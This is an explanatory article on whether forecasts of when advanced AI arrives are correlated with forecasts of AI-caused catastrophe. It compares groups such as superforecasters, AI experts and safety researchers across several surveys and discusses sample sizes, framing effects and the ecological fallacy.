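# Between-group and within-group correlation of AI timeline and catastrophe forecasts

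## What is being compared, and at which levels?

People who survey opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) often ask both when machines will match or exceed humans across most kinds of work and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Groups that give earlier dates tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. It doesn't follow that the people with the earliest dates inside a group are the most worried, or that anyone is worried because of their dates.

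The between-group comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The AI experts generally expected AI to reach certain capabilities somewhat sooner than the other participants did, and their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters.

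Within one group, the link can be much weaker. In February 2026, before a summit, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk each gave a date and a risk estimate. The correlation between the two was only −0.25, according to the organisers' report, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear link between earlier dates and higher risk, and 0 would mean no linear link.

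This contrast is only a starting point, because it compares different people answering different questions more than three years apart. It was also reasonable in 2022 to say that superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence later than experts did, but that is a poor summary now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster on a later panel put it at 2047 and the median expert at 2050.

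### What the respondents are forecasting

A timeline is a person's forecast of when a stated level of advanced AI will arrive, usually the year by which they give it a 50% chance. The date depends heavily on the level stated, as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) shows. The research group AI Impacts has run this survey repeatedly since 2016 with researchers who have published in leading machine-learning venues. Some respondents are asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others are asked about full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported 50% dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, even though a machine that can do every task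 should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

They don't know why the gap exists. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the automation question also work through four occupations first, including truck driver and surgeon, which may make full automation seem further off. The gap persisted in the next wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

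Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. When Grace and colleagues gave respondents a probability and asked for the year, the 50% forecast for HLMI was 17 years away. When they gave the years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, which is a large difference between groups but smaller than the 17-year difference between question formats.

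Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term than HLMI because each survey team writes its own definition:

- Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used AI systems that are better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.
- The organisers of the 2026 summit used AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, manual ones included. One attendee said that restricting the question to computer jobs would bring the answer forward by one to three years.
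- The Forecasting Research Institute used a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The institute's panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (the median expert said 80%). They then gave a year, assuming this happens, and the median was 2050. Someone who gave both median answers would put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional 50% date falls somewhere between. The 17-year gap between the summit attendees' median of 2033 and these experts' 2050 is therefore partly a difference of opinion and partly a difference in what they were forecasting.

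Transformative AI is usually defined by its effect on the world, often on economic growth. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or an equally profound transformation. The same group's median was 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. The first probability is more than three times the second, though people often treat the two terms as interchangeable.

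A risk estimate is a person's probability that AI causes a stated catastrophe, usually by a stated date. Here the event varies at least as much. Extinction is the narrowest event. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, is broader and much vaguer. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers behind the tournament, explains that they asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. An event can count as mass death without counting as disempowerment, such as an engineered pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity before civilisation recovers. A comfortable future in which machines make every important decision might count only as disempowerment.

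ESPAI respondents in 2023 each got one of three wordings of a question about the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about "future AI advances", and still 5% when it added "within the next 100 years". The median was 10% when the question asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is odd, because a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording alone doubled the median. Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme case from earlier work by Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The low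 answers came from people who had first seen example odds of rare events.

Respondents also interpret the same terms differently, so two who picture the same future could give quite different probabilities. One summit attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it.

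*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects of this kind among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that its two writers reposted in October 2026, makes the stronger complaint that these probabilities may be nothing more than guesses, unlike forecasts from a validated model. That is a serious objection to basing policy on an estimate of 5% or 20%. It is a weaker objection to studying how beliefs are related, because a guess still records what someone thinks, and researchers can test whether people who guess early dates also guess high risk.

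### Who is in the groups

Five groups recur in the evidence. Superforecasters have a record of high accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments, but nobody has yet been able to score them on questions that run to 2100. AI domain experts are people recruited to a forecasting study for their knowledge of AI or AI risk. Machine-learning authors are the ESPAI respondents (2,778 in 2023), who had published at one of six leading venues. AI safety researchers work on preventing harm from advanced AI, and the summit attendees are a small, senior sample drawn largely from that field. Academic economists are a more recent addition. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared them with AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public.

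The label "expert" covers different people in different studies, so an average for "experts" describes only those who answered under that label in that year. In the 2022 tournament's AI results, an expert is someone recruited for expertise in AI, while the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. Groups can also overlap, since a machine-learning author may be a safety researcher. The machine-learning sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues that supply the invitation list, according to the survey team as reported by Portfolio.

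### Four ways to compare the answers

If each person gives a date and a risk estimate, one can measure four different relations between the two, and these can conflict.

| Relation | What is compared | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group correlation | The average date and average risk estimate of each group | Do groups with earlier dates report higher risk? |
| Within-group correlation | Individuals in one group, each measured against that group's average | Does a superforecaster with an earlier date than other superforecasters also report more risk than they do? |
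| Pooled correlation | All individuals, with group membership ignored | In a mixed crowd, do people with earlier dates report higher risk? |
| Within-person relation | One person's risk estimate under two different dates | If this person came to expect AI sooner, would their risk estimate rise? |

Timelines are treated as dates throughout, so 2060 is a higher value than 2035, and a negative correlation means that earlier dates go with higher risk. The correlation among the summit attendees is −0.25, which is weak but has the sign one would expect if short timelines and worry go together.

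Although the pooled correlation is the easiest to compute, it is the hardest to interpret because it mixes the between-group and within-group relations in proportions that depend on whom the researchers invited. If a sample combines a hundred safety researchers with a hundred 2022-style superforecasters, the pooled correlation will largely reflect the difference between the two groups' average forecasts. Removing one group may shrink the correlation to almost nothing, even though no individual forecast has changed.

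Within-group and within-person relations are also easy to confuse. Two colleagues with different timelines differ in many other ways, such as what they have read and how hard they think it is to control a capable system. The within-person relation holds these differences fixed and changes only the date. Researchers can study it by following the same people over several years, or by asking for conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives by, or at, a stated date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports something close to conditional risk. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The median expert forecast for 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress.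 The rapid scenario specifies how capable AI becomes as well as when, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, and the two medians need not belong to the same person. It is still much closer to the within-person question than any comparison of groups.

The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. Someone commits it by concluding from the group averages that individuals who forecast earlier dates also forecast higher risk. In the 2004 American presidential election, George W. Bush won the fifteen poorest states and John Kerry won most of the richest, yet Bush won 62% of voters with incomes above $200,000 and 36% of those with incomes of $15,000 or less. An observer with only state-level data might have wrongly guessed that poorer people voted for Bush. Similarly, the relation between dates and risk among individual forecasters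 may or may not match the relation between the averages for safety researchers and superforecasters, and the averages alone can't show whether it does.

### Why the answer matters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a more than hundredfold difference. It would be useful to know what kind of evidence could narrow this gap.

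If timelines drive risk estimates, evidence about AI progress should resolve much of the disagreement about risk. Sceptics who saw AI advance faster than they predicted would shorten their timelines and raise their risk estimates, and a long stall would lead concerned participants to lower theirs. This could happen soon, because questions about progress resolve quickly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively, compared with a baseline of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a measurement of just over three hours for a new model.

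If timelines contribute little, results like that will lead people to agree more about dates but disagree as much as before about danger. They would then have to argue about other things, such as whether people can control very capable systems and how governments would respond to early accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute already reports some of this among panelists who wrote about fast and slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they still disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first.

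## Do groups with shorter timelines report higher risk?

Groups with shorter timelines usually report higher risk in the few studies that allow a comparison. The clearest case is the 2022 XPT, where the median AI expert expected advanced AI 14 years sooner than the median superforecaster and put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high. But the evidence is thin, because very few surveys have asked more than one group about both timelines and risk, and some of the groups had fewer than ten members. By 2026, experts and superforecasters were also giving nearly the same dates.

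An older survey shows the same pattern. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the year by which respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing. The median was 2040 across all 170 respondents and 2050 among the 29 most-cited authors who replied. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity, assuming that such a machine would exist at some point. On average the whole sample gave 18% to the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, and the most-cited authors gave 8%. Given that assumption, doubt that the machine would ever exist can't by itself explain the most-cited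 authors' lower figure.

The table lists groups for which a single study reports both a date and a risk estimate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the tournament's forecast dates, and a companion post by Hadshar its risk estimates. The 2026 panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

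| Study | Group | Median 50% date | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | All four groups (170 people) | 2040, human-level machine intelligence | 18% (mean), existential catastrophe if such a machine exists |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most-cited AI authors (29) | 2050, same question | 8% (mean), same question |
| XPT, 2022 (Hadshar) | Superforecasters (32–34 for the date, 88 for risk) | 2060, AI that passes four tests | 0.38% extinction and 2.13% mass death by 2100 |
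| XPT, 2022 (Hadshar) | AI domain experts (9 for the date, 29–30 for risk) | 2046, same question | 3% extinction and 12% mass death by 2100 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Machine-learning authors (2,778 in the whole survey) | 2047, HLMI | 5%, extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Summit survey, 2026 | AI safety leaders (59) | 2033, AGI | 25%, extinction or disempowerment by 2100 |
| LEAP, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts | 2050, AGI if it arrives before 2100 | 62%, an AI-driven harm event by 2050 |
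| LEAP, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Superforecasters | 2047, same question | 70%, same question |

It makes sense to compare rows from the same study, but comparing rows from different studies is much more likely to mislead because the studies can ask about different outcomes. For example, the 62% and 70% at the bottom are for an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is far less severe than extinction.

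### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so the two totals are probably swapped. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for good written rationales and also paid for accuracy. Accuracy on questions that run to 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and scored well if those predictions were close.

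This exercise demanded much more of participants than an ordinary survey, in which a respondent may spend a minute on the probability of extinction. The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The date question asked when developers would train, test and make public a single AI system that met four conditions. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions competently across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar calls such a system "advanced AI". The superforecasters thought it would be easier to build than AGI, a machine that could replace human workers, since they gave advanced AI even odds by 2060 but thought AGI unlikely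 even by 2070.

The median superforecaster's 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, and the median AI expert's ran from 2029 to 2100. Each group's central date (2060 for superforecasters, 2046 for experts) falls well inside the other's range, so the groups disagreed less about timing than the central dates alone suggest.

Sample size is a bigger problem, because only nine AI experts answered the date question. A standard 95% confidence interval for the median of nine answers runs from the second-earliest answer to the second-latest, which is most of the spread. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the experts' central dates also rose by 35%, while the superforecasters' fell by 38%. Recruiting one or two different experts could have moved the expert median by years. The median was also 2046 among the 23 or 24 experts of all kinds who answered, including specialists in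 nuclear and biological risk. This larger sample helps a little, but it includes the nine AI experts, so it isn't an independent check.

Many more people answered the risk questions than gave a date, so the two expert medians describe rather different sets of people. At least twenty AI experts gave a probability of extinction but no date. Their dates might have been close to the nine dates the tournament collected, but nobody can check that from the medians.

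The experts gave higher probabilities than the other group for both extinction (a world population below 5,000) and catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity) at every deadline, but the ratio between the groups was smaller for later deadlines. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02%, 200 times the other group's 0.0001%. The ratio was about 37 for extinction by 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and about 8 by 2100. For catastrophe, it fell from 35 for the 2030 deadline to about 6 for 2100.

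One would expect this pattern if the experts thought dangerous systems were coming sooner, since a difference in timing matters most for early deadlines. But it is weak evidence, because the largest ratio depends on the difference between one chance in a million and one in a hundred thousand, which few people can distinguish reliably.

AI experts also gave shorter timelines than superforecasters on other questions, but the size of the gap varied. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered a shorter survey without payment for accuracy. The median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. For transformative AI by 2070, defined by explosive economic growth, the medians were 3.8% and 15%. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a 46% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters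 gave 20.5%.

The size of the gap in timelines also depended on the answer format. About 26% of superforecasters and 36% of all experts gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, a difference of 10 percentage points. In the same survey, 38% of superforecasters and 61% of experts agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, a difference of 23 points. The tournament is therefore much stronger evidence that AI experts expected AGI sooner than that they expected it 14 years sooner. The experts also gave a higher risk when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, so timing probably doesn't explain all of the difference in risk.

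The gap in risk also depends on which experts are counted. Hadshar separates the fifth of each group that did best at reciprocal scoring. The five AI experts in this top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, which is below the 0.38% median of the superforecasters as a whole but nearly three times the 0.088% median of the 16 best-scoring superforecasters. Five people are too few to establish much, but their answers do show that the experts, whose overall median was 3%, disagreed a good deal among themselves.

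Recruitment may also have affected that median. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, readers quote figures from the full tournament report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. These figures cover experts in all fields, so those for the AI experts alone could be higher or lower. The tournament compared superforecasters with experts who chose to join and stay, not with the AI field as a whole.

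### A possible exception: researchers in industry

If earlier dates always went with higher risk at the level of groups, any group that expected AGI sooner than another would also be more worried. A survey of 111 people by Field seems to contain a counterexample. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for three of the statements were:

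| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers fit the pattern, since they agreed least with each of the first two statements. Industry respondents don't seem to fit it. They were less inclined than academics to dismiss AGI as too distant, which suggests a shorter timeline, but more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated.

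This exception is fragile because the industry group appears to be small. Field doesn't report how many people in each group rated these statements, but every safety average is a multiple of one-seventh and every industry average a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry. With fourteen respondents, one person moving from one end of the scale to the other would shift the average by 0.29. The gap between industry and academia is 0.25 on the first statement and 0.30 on the second, so one changed answer could eliminate the first gap and nearly eliminate the second. The gaps between safety researchers and academics, 1.32 and 1.70, are too large for one answer to explain, even in a group of seven. However, most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge and may resemble one another for that reason.

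The first statement is also a poor measure of timelines because it combines a belief about timing with a judgment about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 but thinks preparation will take fifty years should disagree with it, as should someone who expects AGI in 2030 and is worried. Someone who expects harmless AGI in 2030 could answer either way. The wording therefore accounts for part of the relation between this statement and concern about catastrophe.

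The third statement is closer to a purely technical belief. It measures timelines only indirectly, since a person might expect AGI soon from some new method, but people who think current methods are sufficient will tend to have shorter timelines. The exception disappears on this measure. Industry respondents had the least confidence in current methods and the least concern about catastrophe, safety researchers had the most of both, and academics were in between. However, the difference between industry and academia is only 0.11, so this isn't good evidence for the pattern either. Field's survey supports a contrast between safety researchers and everyone else, but provides very little evidence about how the other groups compare.

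Field also published correlations between the statements. The correlation between "too far away" and "overstated" is 0.33, so people who think AGI is too remote to worry about also tend to think that others exaggerate the risk. This correlation is pooled across groups, and safety researchers, who score low on both statements, push it up. It would therefore be wrong to quote 0.33 as the correlation among academics or among people in industry.

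Another possible source of confusion is that Field's network of correlated beliefs uses "timelines" to mean when respondents think people *should* build AGI, with options from "as fast as possible" to "never". Respondents who wanted AGI sooner took the risks less seriously. A reader who mistook these preferences for forecasts would conclude that short timelines go with low concern, the reverse of the XPT pattern. In fact, the preferred date had almost no correlation with calling AGI too far away to worry about (0.09, which Field reports as not significant).

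### Economists

Economists would make a useful test because they study technological change and are mostly outside the debate about AI safety. No published survey appears to give both a date for advanced AI and a probability of catastrophe for economists as a separate group. The closest is a survey by Karger and colleagues, who questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and a public sample of 401 between October 2025 and February 2026. But the survey covered AI's effects on the economy, and growth forecasts can't substitute for a probability of catastrophe.

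LEAP includes economists among its experts and has asked about both timelines and catastrophe, but its summaries of those waves give only one median for all experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the first three waves, reports no systematic differences between economists, computer scientists, and industry and policy professionals. This is some indirect evidence that a separate median for economists would be similar. However, those waves asked about AI's progress and its effects on work, science and other fields, so experts who agreed on those questions could still disagree about extinction.

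### What happened when the dates converged

By the time LEAP began in 2025, the earlier difference in expectations between experts and superforecasters had mostly disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups forecast similar progress on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more. In the April and May 2026 wave, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. Their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', though that difference is negligible given that the experts' middle 50% range runs from 2039 to 2065. The gap was larger relative to the time involved on a nearer-term question. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and experts by 2030.

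Superforecasters seem to have changed their views more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The scale measures AI's importance rather than its danger, but the results show how quickly the two groups' general views of AI were converging.

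If the pattern between groups holds, the gap in risk should also have closed or reversed. For smaller disasters, it did reverse. In the next wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The public also gave the latest date for the eight-hour software tasks, 2037. Across the three groups, the earlier a group's date, the higher the probability of harm it gave.

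A perfect ordering of three groups is weak evidence, because it would occur by chance one time in six. The event is also a poor proxy for catastrophe. Panelists were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and someone can expect an accident on that scale while thinking that AI will be good for the world. Many superforecasters seem to hold both views. As a group they gave the earliest dates and the highest probability of harm, but about 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

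The June 2026 wave included a question about the same kind of event as the XPT, but the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians. It is therefore too early to say whether experts still give a higher probability of mass death than superforecasters do, now that the two groups' forecast dates have converged.

The experts' forecasts in that comparison have changed a lot. In 2022 the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, without any assumption about the pace of progress. The median LEAP expert gave slightly less, 10%, even when assuming rapid progress, and 2% under slow progress, which is almost the same as the superforecasters' 2.13% in 2022. The gap between the two groups is probably smaller than it was, unless the 2026 superforecasters are much less worried than those in 2022, which would be strange given how much sooner they now expect AGI.

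LEAP and the XPT recruited different people, so the change between them doesn't show that experts have become less worried. LEAP's panel of economists, policy researchers and industry leaders may never have been as worried as the AI experts who joined the XPT, a tournament on existential risk. This difference could also explain why the experts no longer have the earlier dates. People close to the AI safety field made up a larger share of the XPT's experts than of LEAP's, and the early dates and high risk estimates of 2022 may have come from them. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 still combine a very early date (2033) with a very high risk estimate (25%).

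## Within one group, do people with shorter timelines report higher risk?

People with shorter timelines may report higher risk, but the relation looks weak. The only published correlation between individuals' forecast dates and their risk estimates seems to be the −0.25 among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, and so few people took part that the true figure could be zero. Among machine-learning authors, an informal check of one survey and a regression on another found no relation. The underlying beliefs could still be related, because people give rough and inconsistent answers to these questions, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is.

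### AI safety leaders

The 59 respondents attended the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting. They roughly agreed on timelines, with the middle half putting the year by which AGI is 50% likely between 2031 and 2036. They agreed much less about risk, with the middle half of estimates running from 14% to 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%.

A correlation of −0.25 means that dates and risk estimates share about 6% of their variance (0.25 squared). Someone whose date was one standard deviation (roughly four years) earlier than average would typically have given a risk estimate about 6 percentage points higher than average. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation of the risk estimates, which was 24.2 points. Among people with the same date, the standard deviation would still be about 23.4 points, so knowing an attendee's timeline barely helps predict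 their risk estimate.

It's also unclear whether the relation is real. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which is called Fisher's transformation. Across repeated samples, z follows a nearly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. Here z is −0.255 and the standard error is 0.134, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.517 to 0.007, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.48 and 0.01. The survey is therefore compatible with no relation, and with a moderate one in which dates and risk share more than a fifth of their variance.

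Even this interval is a little too narrow, because it treats the attendees as a random sample from a larger population and assumes roughly bell-shaped answers, though nine of the 59 gave a risk estimate of 70% or more. One unusual respondent can also change the correlation a lot in a sample this small. If the person with the latest date (2045) also gave the lowest risk estimate (5%), that pair of answers would account for roughly a fifth of the correlation.

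The risk question asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, which may have weakened the correlation. The risk from nuclear war or pandemics needn't depend much on when AGI arrives. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that their probability came mostly from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

Attendees' AGI dates were more clearly related to where they wanted the field to direct its resources. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to several problems, including takeover by misaligned AI. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for that problem, and those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. This is some evidence that timelines matter to attendees' thinking, but it isn't evidence about their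 risk estimates, since someone with an early date might want more resources now because little time is left, without thinking the danger any greater. One reader of the results also pointed out that the question was ambiguous, because some attendees may have imagined a fixed budget and others a growing one.

The results from these 59 people can't safely be generalised to AI safety researchers as a whole, because the organisers chose whom to invite and published only the answers of respondents who agreed to make them public. The same reader guessed that the people invited represent perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the report on the survey. The organisers say they checked every claim by hand and found no errors.

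No survey of alignment researchers seems to include a second estimate, though that is where one would expect to find it. Field's correlations pool several groups, and the safety researchers among them were probably too few to analyse separately.

### Machine-learning authors

Machine-learning authors are a much larger group, and most of them don't work on safety. The best-known claim about them comes from Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, who was looking for signs that a general sense of doom shapes people's answers to many separate questions. He checked three pairs of answers in the 2022 ESPAI data:

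- the chance that technological progress speeds up tenfold within two years of human-level AI, against the year by which the respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance
- the chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI, against the chance of human-level AI within 20 years
- the chance of human extinction through loss of control of AI, against the chance of human-level AI within ten years

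Only the third pair compares timing with catastrophe. If people with shorter timelines were more worried, the two probabilities should rise together. Heninger reports that none of the pairs looked correlated, but he judged this by eye and gives no coefficient or sample size. He also thought the survey was probably the wrong source, since he was interested in safety researchers. He wasn't sure whether the result meant that machine-learning authors think carefully about each question or that they have no model of the subject.

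The sample behind the third pair was probably small. Although 738 people took the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues report that only 162 answered the question about loss of control. Only half of the respondents were asked for the probability of human-level AI within a given number of years, while the rest were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. If Heninger used direct answers, he had data from about 80 people or fewer. A correlation of 0.25 is hard to see in a scatter plot of 80 points, particularly when many people give the same round numbers. His check makes a strong relation unlikely, but he could easily have missed a weak one.

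Such small numbers are a consequence of how ESPAI works. The survey team wants to ask many questions without making the survey long, and to find out how much wording matters, so each respondent receives a random selection of questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes this for the wave that Heninger used. In the much larger 2023 wave, the assignments most relevant here were:

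- **The milestone.** 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour.
- **The format of the date question.** Half of respondents got each format, and each person kept the same one throughout.
- **The wording of the extinction question.** 1,321 people answered the basic version, 661 the version about loss of control, and 655 the version with a limit of 100 years.

Nearly everyone (2,704 people) also gave the probability that HLMI, assuming it exists at some point, would have "extremely bad" long-run effects such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says the team assigned questions independently, except that each person got only one date format. The people who got a given date question and a given extinction question are therefore a random subset of the respondents, so a correlation among them should hold for the rest.

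Anyone calculating that correlation would have to keep the two date formats apart. The typical HLMI date differed by 17 years between formats, so mixing them would add a lot of variation unrelated to respondents' beliefs. Correlating ranks would also be better than correlating raw percentages, because 0.01% and 1% are almost the same number on a percentage scale, even though the second is a hundred times as high. Taking logarithms would also solve this, but zero has no logarithm, and a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave zero for an extremely bad outcome.

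AI Impacts has published the anonymised individual answers needed to check this, for the 2022 wave and, with its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), for the 2023 wave. Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the 2023 answers and released his code, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. His report, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, addresses a different problem, how to combine many people's timelines into one forecast. There seems to be no published coefficient relating ESPAI respondents' timelines to their risk estimates, although someone familiar with the data could probably calculate one in an afternoon.

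One comparison between subgroups does fit the between-group pattern. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others and, according to AI Impacts, also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. This relation between subgroup averages would contribute to a correlation calculated across all machine-learning authors, so an analyst should also check whether, among people educated in the same region, those who expect HLMI earlier report higher risk.

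A formal test on a similar population gave a result in the same direction as Heninger's check. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, mostly in late 2019. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The researchers scored these from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad) and calculated each person's expected value. They tested whether this value predicted the logarithm of the number of years until the person's 50% date, using 289 respondents and adjusting for question format, education, workplace and other characteristics.

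More worried respondents did not give earlier dates. The coefficient for optimism was −0.028, so a respondent who was one point more optimistic gave a waiting time about 3% shorter. That is the opposite of the expected direction, but the effect is tiny and not statistically significant. The coefficient for question format was twenty times as large.

However, the score measures general optimism, so it is a poor proxy for a risk estimate. Suppose one person gives a 70% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 30% chance of an extremely bad one, while another gives 80% to "on balance good" and 20% to neutral. Both have an expected value of 0.8, though the first thinks an extinction-level catastrophe is quite likely and the second rules it out. The score could therefore fail to show a real relation between dates and extinction risk.

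### Participants in the 2022 tournament

The XPT collected both kinds of forecast, but very few participants gave a date for advanced AI. To be statistically distinguishable from zero, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.34 among the roughly 33 superforecasters who did, and stronger than about −0.67 among the nine AI experts. The tournament therefore provides little evidence on this question, whatever the correlation in its data.

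In both groups, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of extinction and catastrophe. For example, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 3% among the fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores. For extinction by 2050, the figures were 1.1% and 0.08%.

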